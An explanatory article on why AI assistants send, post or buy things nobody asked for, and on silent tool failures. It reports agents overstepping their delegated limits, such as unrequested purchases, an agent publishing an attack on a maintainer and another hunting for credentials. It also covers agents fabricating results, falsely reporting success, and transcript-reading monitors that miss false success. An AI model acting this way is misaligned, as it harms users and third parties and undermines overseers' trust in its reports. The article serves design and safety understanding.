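# Why AI assistants send the wrong thing without any error message, and what designers can do about it

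## How an assistant turns text into an action

An AI assistant is a language model connected to software that lets it act for a user, such as by sending an email, posting a message, placing an order or changing a file. Many writers call this an "agent". Consumer assistants gained the ability to send email only recently. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, let most paying users send email from the chat through their own Gmail or Outlook accounts, as TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* (2026) reported. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could do the same in Gmail by August, according to TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*.

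In July 2026, a user asked ChatGPT to email three lawyers for quotes. ChatGPT put all three in one thread, so each lawyer learned of the others. Nobody had attacked the system, and no part of it had broken down. But people who ask several lawyers for quotes seldom want them to know about one another, and the email had gone out before the user could object.

### From the request to a tool call

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model can describe sending an email, but other software has to send it.

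A developer writes a list of tools the model can use. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and the arguments it takes, such as a recipient and a text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes this list to the model with the user's request. The model either answers in prose or writes a tool call, a structured request that names one of the tools and fills in its arguments. The model receives only the tool's description and, later, the result, not the program behind the tool.

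The request in the July case left something open. Emailing three lawyers can mean one message with three recipients or three messages with one recipient each. OpenAI's *Function calling*, that company's guide to the same technique, tells programmers to expect zero, one or several calls in a single reply, so a model can express either reading. With invented names, a call that would have the effect the user complained of looks like this:

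```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": ["reyes@firm-a.example",
           "lind@firm-b.example",
           "okoro@firm-c.example"],
    "subject": "Request for a quote",
    "body": "Hello, I am looking for a lawyer and would like a quote."
  }
}
```

The whole mistake is in the "to" line. The text is polite and the addresses are right.

A check could have stood here before the call existed: the assistant could have asked the user whether the lawyers should see each other's names. The developer could also have ruled the mistake out earlier still, when defining the tool. OpenAI's guide advises programmers to structure arguments so that a model cannot express an invalid combination. A send_email tool that accepts exactly one address per call gives the model no way to put three lawyers in one message. (It would also irritate anyone who wants to write to a whole team.)

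The same guide proposes an "intern test" of whether an intern could use the function correctly, knowing only what the model has been told. An intern could fill in a recipient and a text. But to realise that competing lawyers should not be listed together in the "to" line, the intern would need ordinary office sense, which a list of arguments does not supply.

### The harness runs the call

The call is text, and it has no effect outside the conversation until the harness acts on it. Engineers at Anthropic describe the harness as a loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to the right infrastructure. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses the word similarly, for the loop and execution logic at the core of the company's coding agent.

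In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the conversation and the list of tools. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness reads the tool's name and arguments, runs the matching code and adds the result to the conversation. It then starts another turn, and the loop continues until the model replies without a tool call. A long task may take many turns, and the user need not be present for any of them.

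The harness can pause between reading the call and running it. At that point, the call contains the complete action, including the recipients and the text, and nothing has left the user's account. The harness can add a confirmation step by showing the user the call and waiting for an answer. It can also pass the call to a second model for review or apply a fixed rule, such as one that no message may go to several outside addresses at once.

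ChatGPT has the confirmation step. When TechRadar's tester tried the email feature, a dialog box showed what ChatGPT was about to do, with buttons to allow or deny it. He clicked Details to read the exact email, then Allow, and the message reached his work inbox seconds later. Whether a user sees this box depends on the settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a range of settings from "Always ask", where ChatGPT asks even before reading anything from a connected account, to "Allow all actions", which removes the additional prompts and which OpenAI marks as carrying elevated risk. In the lawyers' case, a box would have prevented the accident only if the user had checked the recipients and noticed the problem.

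Published standards recommend a pause of this kind but don't require one. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools. *Tools* (2026), the section of its specification on tool calls, advises applications to show users the inputs of a call before running it, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", meaning leaks of private information. The lawyers' thread is a fair example of an accidental leak. The specification uses "should" for this advice and "must" for its binding rules, and it leaves the design of the user interface to whoever builds the application.

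### The outside service acts and replies

Once the harness runs the call, another company's computers usually do the rest. Google's *Create and send email messages* describes the procedure for Gmail. A program builds a message with a sender, recipients, a subject and a text, encodes it as a string of characters, and passes it to the messages.send function, using credentials that the user has already authorised. Gmail then sends the message to every address in the To, Cc and Bcc fields. The lawyers receive an email from the user's own address, and nothing in the procedure marks it as the work of software. If all three addresses had been in the Bcc field, the same message would have reached the lawyers without showing them each other's addresses.

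Designers can also add checks at this stage. Google lets a program save an email as a draft and send it later, instead of sending it directly. If the harness had permission to create drafts but not to send them, the lawyers' email would have stayed in the user's drafts folder. The Model Context Protocol also lets a tool respond to a call by requesting more input instead of returning a result. A mail tool could use this to ask for confirmation before revealing three strangers' addresses to each other.

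If nothing holds the message back, Gmail sends it and returns a short record. The one below is invented, but it has the form of a sample reply that the software company WSO2 prints in its documentation for sending Gmail messages:

```json
{
  "id": "19f2c7d04b8e61a3",
  "threadId": "19f2c7d04b8e61a3",
  "labelIds": ["SENT"]
}
```

The two long codes identify the message and its thread, and the label confirms that the message was sent. The harness adds this record to the conversation, and the model reads it and writes a closing line to the user. OpenAI's guide gives the example "I've sent that email to Bob." As a last check, the harness could fetch the sent message and compare it with the user's request, but in the lawyers' case this would come too late to do more than prompt an apology.

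When a step fails, the reply should contain an error signal, which is any indication to the model, the harness or a person that the step has failed. The Model Context Protocol defines two kinds. A call to a tool that does not exist, or a request in the wrong format, produces a protocol error, which the model is unlikely to be able to fix. A failure inside the tool produces an ordinary result with the flag "isError" set to true and an explanation that the model can use to try again. The specification's example is a departure date in the past. These signals change what a model does next. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says that Claude will retry an invalid request two or three times, with corrections, before apologising to the user. The email to the lawyers produced neither kind of error, because every address was valid and every step ran as designed.

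### Why a chatbot's error waits and an assistant's does not

A chatbot without tools could have written the same bad email, with the same three addresses at the top. But the user would have had to copy it into Gmail and press Send, and could have corrected the error before anyone received it.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 publicly documented incidents in which an AI system failed the people using or encountering it. They argue that design guidance for earlier systems assumed a person would look at each output, because "acting on the world remained the user's own step". An assistant takes that step itself, and the more it does between points of human involvement, the less the user can see, stop or reverse.

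In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist during a two-hour conversation. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted another company's production database. Neither user had asked for what the system did, but the journalist could have closed the window at any time, while the company's founder found out about the deletion only after it was complete.

The wait gives the reader a chance to catch an error, but readers do not always take it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them with little scrutiny. All 12 failure types they identified also occurred at low autonomy, where the user takes part at every step. Because their data come from reported incidents, they cannot show how often either kind of system goes wrong. They do support the narrower claim that someone must act on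 a chatbot's error before it reaches a third party, while an assistant's error can reach one without that step.

### What survives for the undoing

Most tool calls are less worrying. Looking up the weather or searching a mailbox changes nothing outside the conversation. A consequential action, such as a message, a payment or a deletion, has effects outside the conversation and does harm if it is wrong. OpenAI's help page on permissions uses similar criteria. It says an action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo, and its first example is sending an email.

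Consequential actions differ widely in how hard they are to undo. An action is reversible if enough survives to fully restore the earlier state, and irreversible otherwise.

A file in the trash stays intact, and one command restores it. Gmail messages work the same way, and Google's *REST Resource* lists an "untrash" function alongside "trash". Nylas, a company that sells email software, says trashed messages can be recovered for 30 days. A permanently deleted file cannot be restored unless someone kept a backup. Google's *Method*, the reference entry for permanent deletion in Gmail, warns that the operation "cannot be undone" and tells programmers to prefer the trash.

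An unsent draft is the easiest case. Everything survives, nobody else has seen it, and the user can rewrite it or throw it away.

A sender cannot undo an email once someone has read it. Having a copy does not help, because the sender cannot make the reader forget what they read, and Gmail's list of functions for messages includes none that retrieves a message from another person's mailbox. The user in the July case could write to the lawyers again to explain or apologise. That would be a compensating action, a later action that offsets one that cannot be undone, but each lawyer would still know who the other two were.

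Software captures this difference only roughly. Under the Model Context Protocol, a developer can label a tool as "read-only" or "destructive", and a harness can use the labels to decide when to ask the user first. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, explains that "destructive" means the opposite of "additive". Sending an email adds a message and destroys nothing, so a developer could in good faith label send_email as non-destructive. A harness that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions would then let the lawyers' email through. Another label marks tools that reach outside parties, but the post presents it mainly as a reason to be wary of what those tools bring back. The post also states that all these labels are hints and enforce nothing.

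### Five places for a check

The user can review the proposed email and its three recipients, then approve or reject it before the harness sends anything. The assistant can recognise that the request is ambiguous and ask whether the lawyers may know of each other. A second model can compare each proposed call with the user's request and block those that do not fit. Fixed permissions in the harness or the mail service can refuse or hold certain calls, such as one message to several outside addresses, regardless of the model's judgement. After the decision to send, a delay or an undo function can let the user take the email back before a lawyer opens it.

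## What assistants have sent, posted and bought unchecked

The public knows about the email to the three lawyers because the user complained. Complaints like this are the main public evidence of what assistants do unchecked. Two groups of researchers have collected many of them, one from AI incident databases and the other from Reddit. These collections show what goes wrong but can't show how often.

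### 695 reported incidents

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, searched two public catalogues of AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. Together these held 3,754 records in June 2026, each with a summary and links to press reports. The researchers looked for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates, which they checked against the linked news reports. They discarded 255 because the system was not an agent, it had caused no failure, or the harm came from something other than its dealings with people (a dispute over training data, for example), which left 695 for the study.

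The researchers also checked 280 randomly chosen records that the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If that share holds for the rest, the two catalogues contain about 200 more such incidents.

The researchers sorted the incidents by type of failure and by autonomy. At high autonomy, the system makes decisions and carries them out, while the user hands over the task, approves proposals or looks on. Five of the 12 types bear most directly on unwanted actions:

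| What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
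| Nobody could undo or properly remedy the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

One incident can count under several types, so the rows overlap. The categories seem reliable. Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents, and their chance-corrected agreement on the types ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

The first row covers much more than emails and orders. An Asian student at MIT asked the image editor Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. This edit counts as going beyond the request, but she could see the picture and throw it away. The 91 incidents at high autonomy are more like the lawyers' email.

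Actions beyond the request make up about 38% of the incidents at both levels of autonomy. But in about 1% of the low-autonomy incidents and 22% of the high-autonomy ones, the failure was visible and nobody had a real chance to stop it. The high-autonomy cases of this kind include the deletion of a database at the company PocketOS. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences between reported cases. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so comparing the two levels partly means comparing older products with newer ones.

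The count of unnoticed errors also omits those that never came to light and most of those that companies caught internally. One of the 152 it includes came from Lovable, a service whose agent builds applications. The agent reversed an access check, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

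### Complaints on Reddit

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what they call delegation failures, in which an agent departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out a task, whatever the outcome. An agent that finds the right answer but makes a purchase the user didn't expect would count.

The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described at least one delegation failure, and found 6,623 separate failures in them. The researchers compared the model's results with human judgements on a sample of 95 posts. Of the failures the model flagged, 95% were correct, but it found only about two-thirds of those present.

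In 498 of the 6,623 failures (7.5%), the agent went beyond the scope of its task. In 276 (4.2%), it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 81 (1.2%), it asked when it should have gone ahead.

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. The 7.5% could be correct whether agents exceed their task in one job out of ten or one out of ten thousand. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the jobs that went well, which people seldom post about.

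Complaints that an agent failed to ask a question outnumber complaints that it asked a needless one by more than three to one. This ratio alone doesn't show that agents ask too rarely, because needless questions take only a moment to answer and fewer people may bother to write about them. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced agent users, those who rated needless questions gave them about 1.9 out of 5 for severity, one of the lowest scores among the 23 types of failure.

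The survey also suggests that complaints are a poor measure of what people experience. The researchers ranked the types of failure by how often they appeared on Reddit and by how many participants had met them, and the two rankings had almost no correlation. Unprompted recall was not much more reliable. When the survey opened by asking for an example from their own experience, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific delegation failure. They remembered many others after reading short written scenarios.

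Programmers are heavily represented in both the posts and the survey, which matters for email because a programmer can usually compare two versions of a file and restore the old one.

### Orders and bookings

In 2025, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could use websites, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. He wrote that Operator "all on its own" ordered a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to his card. The case rests on his own report. Wang and colleagues use it as an example of an agent turning a request for information into an action, and say that an agent able only to report what it found would have produced a list. The journalist had no say in the purchase until it was complete, but a refund of about $31 would have covered most of his loss.

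Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for services from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, according to *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services He Never Asked For* (Smith, 2026). This story, too, rests on the user's word, and it appeared on a community site for programmers, so it is weaker evidence than the egg story. Posta was not sure what else the agent had touched, which matters because a customer has to know about a service before he can cancel it.

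Some booking mistakes can't be fixed with a refund. An agent reportedly removed another member from a gym's waiting list while testing what it could do in the booking system. When asked to undo this, it replied that it could not restore the member's place. That member had never dealt with the agent or its user.

### Messages in the user's name

In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, was trying out Instinct, an invitation-only personal assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* says she reported that it had sent an email from her account without her approval. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes her as saying it "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first".

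The evidence is Stanton's own account. Spear Street Technology later said that it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions, which gives her account some support. By her description, the email did no harm and needed no correction, but she still disconnected her email account, writing that "one unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero."

Her response was drastic. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing an agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to rewrite their instructions or check more of the work by hand.

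Disconnecting an account stops an assistant from sending more email from it, but the assistant may keep the data it has already taken. The AI Downside recounts that another Instinct tester, Claire Vo, cut off its access to her Google account and still received a summary of her inbox hours later. When she asked why, the assistant replied that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. A third tester, Peter Yang, said it would not delete his Gmail records until the company responded to public complaints by adding a deletion tool.

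In a 2018 case that Wang and colleagues include, an Amazon Alexa in Portland mistook a couple's private conversation for a command, recorded it and sent the audio to an employee of the husband. Unlike Stanton, who found out for herself, the couple learned of this only when the employee told them, and might never have known otherwise. Alexa did not run on a large language model at the time, but the recording reached a real contact through a working feature, much as the lawyers' email did.

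The evidence for a more dramatic case is much weaker. In September 2026, a user alleged that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's Gmail account without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026). IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reported that two days later the screenshots were still unverified and no independent evidence confirmed that the email had been sent.

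The FBI email may be real, but so far it is only an allegation. The sent message with its Gmail identifier, or confirmation from the FBI, would be much better evidence than a screenshot. The promise of "no more" in the headline proves little, because a chatbot can write an apology for an email that does not exist. Agents misreported their own actions in 679 (10.3%) of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues collected.

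### Posts and public replies

Unlike an email, a public post can reach anyone. In 2026, an agent built on OpenClaw, software for running autonomous agents, was asked to contribute code to a project. A volunteer maintainer rejected the agent's proposed change because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Wang and colleagues observe that the request was about code, but the agent ended up acting on a named person's reputation. Whoever controls the site can delete such a post, but people may already have read or copied it.

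The coding tool Cursor had an AI support agent named "Sam". In 2025, customers wrote in about a login bug, and Sam replied that the behaviour was intended because company policy allowed only one device. Cursor had no such policy. Customers took the answer as official because it came through the company's own support channel. They complained in public, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Correcting the statement could not make customers who had left come back. Nobody had attacked the agent, its replies reached the right people, and the rule it made up sounded sensible, like those some software companies have.

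Amazon published product listings on behalf of independent retailers without their knowledge, using information from their public websites. Some listings showed AI-generated images instead of the retailer's photographs, or prices and stock that did not match the retailer's site. Shoppers could not tell from the page that no merchant had written or seen it.

### Text that people published themselves

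People also let AI errors through when they publish the work themselves. The consulting firm Deloitte used the language model GPT-4o to help prepare an A$440,000 report for an Australian government department. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte could have found both by looking up the sources, but an academic outside the firm found them after publication.

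In 2025, Apple's system for summarising notifications condensed BBC News alerts about a darts semi-final into an announcement that a player had won the championship, though the final had not yet taken place. The software wrote and delivered the summary in the same step, so neither the BBC nor Apple could read it first.

Wang and colleagues use both cases to illustrate failures at low autonomy. Apple's system needed a pause, but Deloitte already had one, and the invented references got through because they looked real.

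A false news story can also make work for people unconnected to the publisher. NewsBreak's AI published a story about a Christmas Day murder that never happened. The story spread online, and the local police had to deny it publicly, but they had no way to reach everyone who had read it.

### Why discovery comes late

Most of these actions looked ordinary. People buy eggs through Instacart, and support staff explain company policies. The attack on the volunteer is harder to see as a reasonable reading of the request, but the agent carried it out in routine steps, by searching for information, writing a text and publishing it. Nothing in the accounts suggests that a shop refused an order or that a mail server returned an error.

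The companies that process an assistant's action can't easily tell when the user did not want it. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's report from a banking conference, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). In the case of the eggs, the card company could see the merchant and the amount, but not that the journalist had asked Operator to "find" them. Similarly, a mail service can tell that a message came from an authorised program, but it can't see what the user told that program to do.

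So the user or the recipient has to discover the problem, and they may not recognise it at first. Cursor's customers drew attention to Sam's answer while believing that the policy was real.

In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, the failure types that participants rated as more severe were generally also the ones they expected to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types. They rated acting without asking as both severe and hard to notice. These ratings are expectations, and the study did not test whether participants would notice the failures in practice. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. Experience may have taught them to spot it, but the difference could also arise because people can only report failures they noticed.

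## Why a wrong action comes back marked as a success

A report of success can mislead in two ways. In an unwanted action, the software does exactly what the model requested, but the user did not want it done, as with the email to the three lawyers. In a silent failure, a step fails or returns wrong data but looks like a success. For instance, a database might ignore one of two search conditions and return a count that is far too high without warning.

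The two are easy to confuse because neither produces an error message, but they need different checks. Counting the database's records by hand can show that its number is wrong, but checking Gmail's records can't show that the lawyers' email was wrong, because those records are correct.

### A confirmed email that nobody had asked for

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a programmer who helped create the Go language, received an email thanking him for his life's work. It came from Claude Opus 4.5, one of several agents in AI Village, a project in which the nonprofit Sage gives AI agents their own computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. The goal that week was "Do random acts of kindness!" Nobody had told the agent to write to Pike, who responded with a furious public post.

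Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the episode from the project's published logs. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change he had published, which reveals the author's email. It then opened Gmail in a browser, as a person would, and spent about six minutes typing the address, a subject line and six paragraphs of thanks. It kept careful notes as it worked. One recorded that it had typed the text but had not yet checked it with a screenshot or clicked Send.

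After clicking Send, the agent went through a checklist named "Law M verification" in its notes. The "Message sent" notice had appeared, the sent folder had grown from 58 emails to 59, and the new message was at the top with the right time. The agent marked the task complete and began looking for its next recipient.

A delivery check like this one compares the action the model requested with the record of what happened. In Pike's case the two matched. The mistake was in the request, and a sent folder doesn't show whether the recipient wanted the message or whether the people running the agent would have approved it. The agent could have reopened the email and compared it word for word with its draft, or asked for a read receipt, but either would only have given stronger evidence that the unwanted email had gone out.

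The error signal came from people instead. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to developers and educators before two recipients, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary on the project's own site.

It is debatable how far the organisers can call the email unwanted, because they had set a vague goal and supplied the accounts, and an email is an obvious way to be kind to a stranger. But they did not defend it as what they had intended. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said they had since told the agents not to send unsolicited email, and probably should have done so when the agents began writing to organisations.

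That earlier episode involved more familiar errors. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the project's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks, most of them containing factual errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, which limited the damage. Mail to a nonexistent address normally bounces, so some of those failures would have produced an error signal, whereas the email to Pike went to a real address. Willison argues that the project's account dwells on the agents' mistakes and misses the main problem, which was that they could write to strangers without any human review. The Pike email supports his argument, because correcting its facts would not have made it welcome.

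### Four reasons for an unwanted action

Anthropic's post about its coding agent, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, draws on the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour and gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes more initiative than the user would approve. In one case adapted from the log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and searched the computer for other credentials without asking. Anthropic considers this behaviour hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

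An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. It might think that a shared resource is a test copy, or that a colleague's branch (a separate line of work on the same code) is its own.

In an attack usually called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file, web page or tool result to redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the post that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

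It can be hard to tell overeagerness from an honest mistake. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic attributes a deletion of this kind to overeagerness, but also says the agent misinterpreted the instruction. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else.

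The Pike email fits overeagerness best, while the lawyers' email looks more like an honest mistake about who would see what.

### Where silent failures begin

An assistant usually reaches a database or a shop through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Web APIs attach a status code to each reply. The code 200 means that the request succeeded, but it does not guarantee that the reply answers the question.

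In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. For example, a program searching NCBI's biological databases for human samples must write "human[orgn]", but the researchers wrote "organism=human". For at least one misnamed filter, ten of the 15 APIs returned the count for the unfiltered search with code 200, which means success. The worst count was 691 times too large. Some APIs also cut long lists short without notice, or dropped a filter when its value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one of these ways.

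The fault often arises before the model reads the tool's result. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 scientific tools that agents can use through a platform called ToolUniverse, and confirmed 91 silent failures by hand. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that adapts an API for the agent. Missing data was the most common problem. The researchers built their tests around suspected gaps, so the 91 cases show where silent failures come from but not how common they are. In the study, the agent generally disclosed explicit failures, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete.

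### Agents notice error messages more than wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured this difference using 24 simulated multi-step tasks in settings such as travel booking, share trading and messaging. The study ran 1,920 trials on six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Most contained a single planted fault, and the rest were controls with no fault.

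Three of the faults produced an explicit error: a tool timed out, was no longer available, or rejected a request because an argument had been renamed. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. Another model, which was not told which trials contained a fault, then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

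Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. But they also did so in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked properly. With so many false alarms, the agents probably flagged some of the wrong values by chance, and so recognized fewer than 58.8% of them.

The three explicit errors required quite different responses (try again, find another tool, rewrite the request), yet agents detected them at rates within a percentage point of each other. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content a tool returns.

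The measurement counts an agent as missing a problem if it noticed the problem but wrote nothing about it, and the judge agreed with a human reader in only 86% of the 92 trials that both assessed. These weaknesses make the exact rates uncertain, but they seem unlikely to explain the 32-point gap.

More deliberation did not help the models recover from the fault. Each model family included a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a model that answers more directly. The reasoning models detected problems less often, by 9.3 percentage points, and changed their next step more often, by 10.4 points.

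Wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated systems. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. According to Kraishan, this is because a wrong value that the agent only reads changes what it reports, not what it does. That distinction doesn't hold when an assistant sends its report to a client, because the report is then part of what it does.

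### Invented results

If a tool returns nothing usable, an honest agent reports that. Two groups of researchers have measured how often agents give an answer anyway.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as what the balance of a particular bank account was. To answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool, but the tool never returned a usable value. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer. The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's reply could not support, or if it refused to answer and gave a false reason, such as a lack of permission.

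Under a typical set of business instructions, 14.1% of answers were dishonest, nearly all because they presented an unsupported value. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed. No answers were dishonest when the tool's reply carried the status "error", but 45.3% were when it carried the status "ok" and had "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. The rate was 23.3% for garbled values and 3.5% for replies cut off before the value.

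These figures count both invented answers and garbled ones. After receiving a garbled reply, an agent might make up a believable balance, such as $4,182.30, or pass on the garble and report a balance of "#Zx!!". A human reader would spot the second error at once, but a program that copies the answer into a form might not.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, avoided this ambiguity by checking final answers against known correct ones. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and caused a fault in 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The rate rose to 38.3% when the tool returned only part of the data. In one run, an agent received only half the rows, added them up correctly, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

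Kaynar and colleagues found that, in runs with a lasting, visible error, agents gave false answers more often after few retries than after many. Agents that repeated the failing call at most once gave false answers in 20.7% of cases, compared with 7.0% for those that repeated it three or more times. When the data was incomplete or garbled, agents seldom retried the call at all. The researchers call this "silent ingestion," meaning that the agent accepts the bad data the first time it arrives and builds on it.

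The two studies disagree about the effect of an explicit error. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, it eliminated dishonest answers, but in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, 15.3% of runs with a "permission denied" error still ended in a false answer. The tasks may explain the difference. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value that the agent could get from only one place. Kaynar and colleagues' tasks had several steps and an alternative route to the answer, which gave an agent more chances to go wrong after the error.

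Kaynar and colleagues also found that false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when they stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's result, but Kraishan compared separately trained models, while Kaynar and colleagues used the same models with and without written reasoning. Still, choosing a reasoning model does not reliably protect against silent failures.

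### False success, and why model judges miss it

A false success occurs when an assistant reports that it has completed a task but the records show that it has not. A tool that fails silently can cause this, but it can also happen when the tools work.

In February 2026, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues recount in *Agents of Chaos*. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some pressing, and with the researcher's approval, it reset the email program on its own machine and announced that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The reset had only cut Ash off from its own mail. This is one case from an exercise in which researchers were trying to make agents fail, so it shows only that false reports of success occur outside simulations.

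*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is the best source on how often agents falsely report success. It analyses 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program checks the final state of the company's database. In a typical false success, an airline agent tells a customer it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund.

Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended in a false success. That is about 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. The share varied widely by setting:

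| Setting | Share of failures reported as successes |
|---|---|
| Airline and retail customer service | 45–48% |
| Telecom customer service | 3% |
| AppWorld, tasks in personal apps | 75.8% |

The AppWorld figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so it is weak evidence about current assistants. It also covers only failed runs in which the agent explicitly recorded success or failure, and Advani left out agent designs that recorded success every time they finished.

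The newer models in the customer-service runs differed greatly in how often they reported failures as successes, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In the runs Advani inspected, Qwen3-Max-Thinking inferred that the action should have worked and reported that it had, without checking the database.

Companies often monitor agents with a second model that reads the transcript and judges whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five sets of instructions, and scored them by how often they rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even with a full specification of the task.

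The judges were responding to the agent's wording. False and real successes both end with a sentence such as "your return request has been submitted", while an agent that fails honestly writes that it was unable to help. Judges rated a task as much more likely to be complete when the transcript's wording was confident, whether or not the agent had completed it. Removing the agent's closing message before the judge read the transcript gave the best result, which fits this explanation. In AppWorld, where the agents wrote no closing message, the judges did barely better than guessing and seemed to take a long series of tool calls as a sign of success.

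Advani got better results with a much simpler program, a classifier trained on word patterns in transcripts whose outcomes were known. It scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When each method could flag 10% of transcripts for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani moved it between airline and retail transcripts. Like the judges, it reads only the transcript, so it cannot check the database for the refund.

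### What reduces silent failures

The most direct remedy is for the tool to report that it failed. Kaynar and colleagues tested this by changing only what a tool returned when a fault occurred. They found that 35.2% of runs ended in a false answer when the tool returned part of the data, compared with 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable.

Reporting the failure can also lead the agent to the right answer. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs, so that the agents used a misnamed filter, and 89.8% of their answers were wrong. The researchers then had the harness check each request against the API's published list of filters and reject any name not on it. Wrong answers fell to 21.0%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. A rejected request gives the agent a reason to look for the right name, which it lacks when it gets back a plausible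 number.

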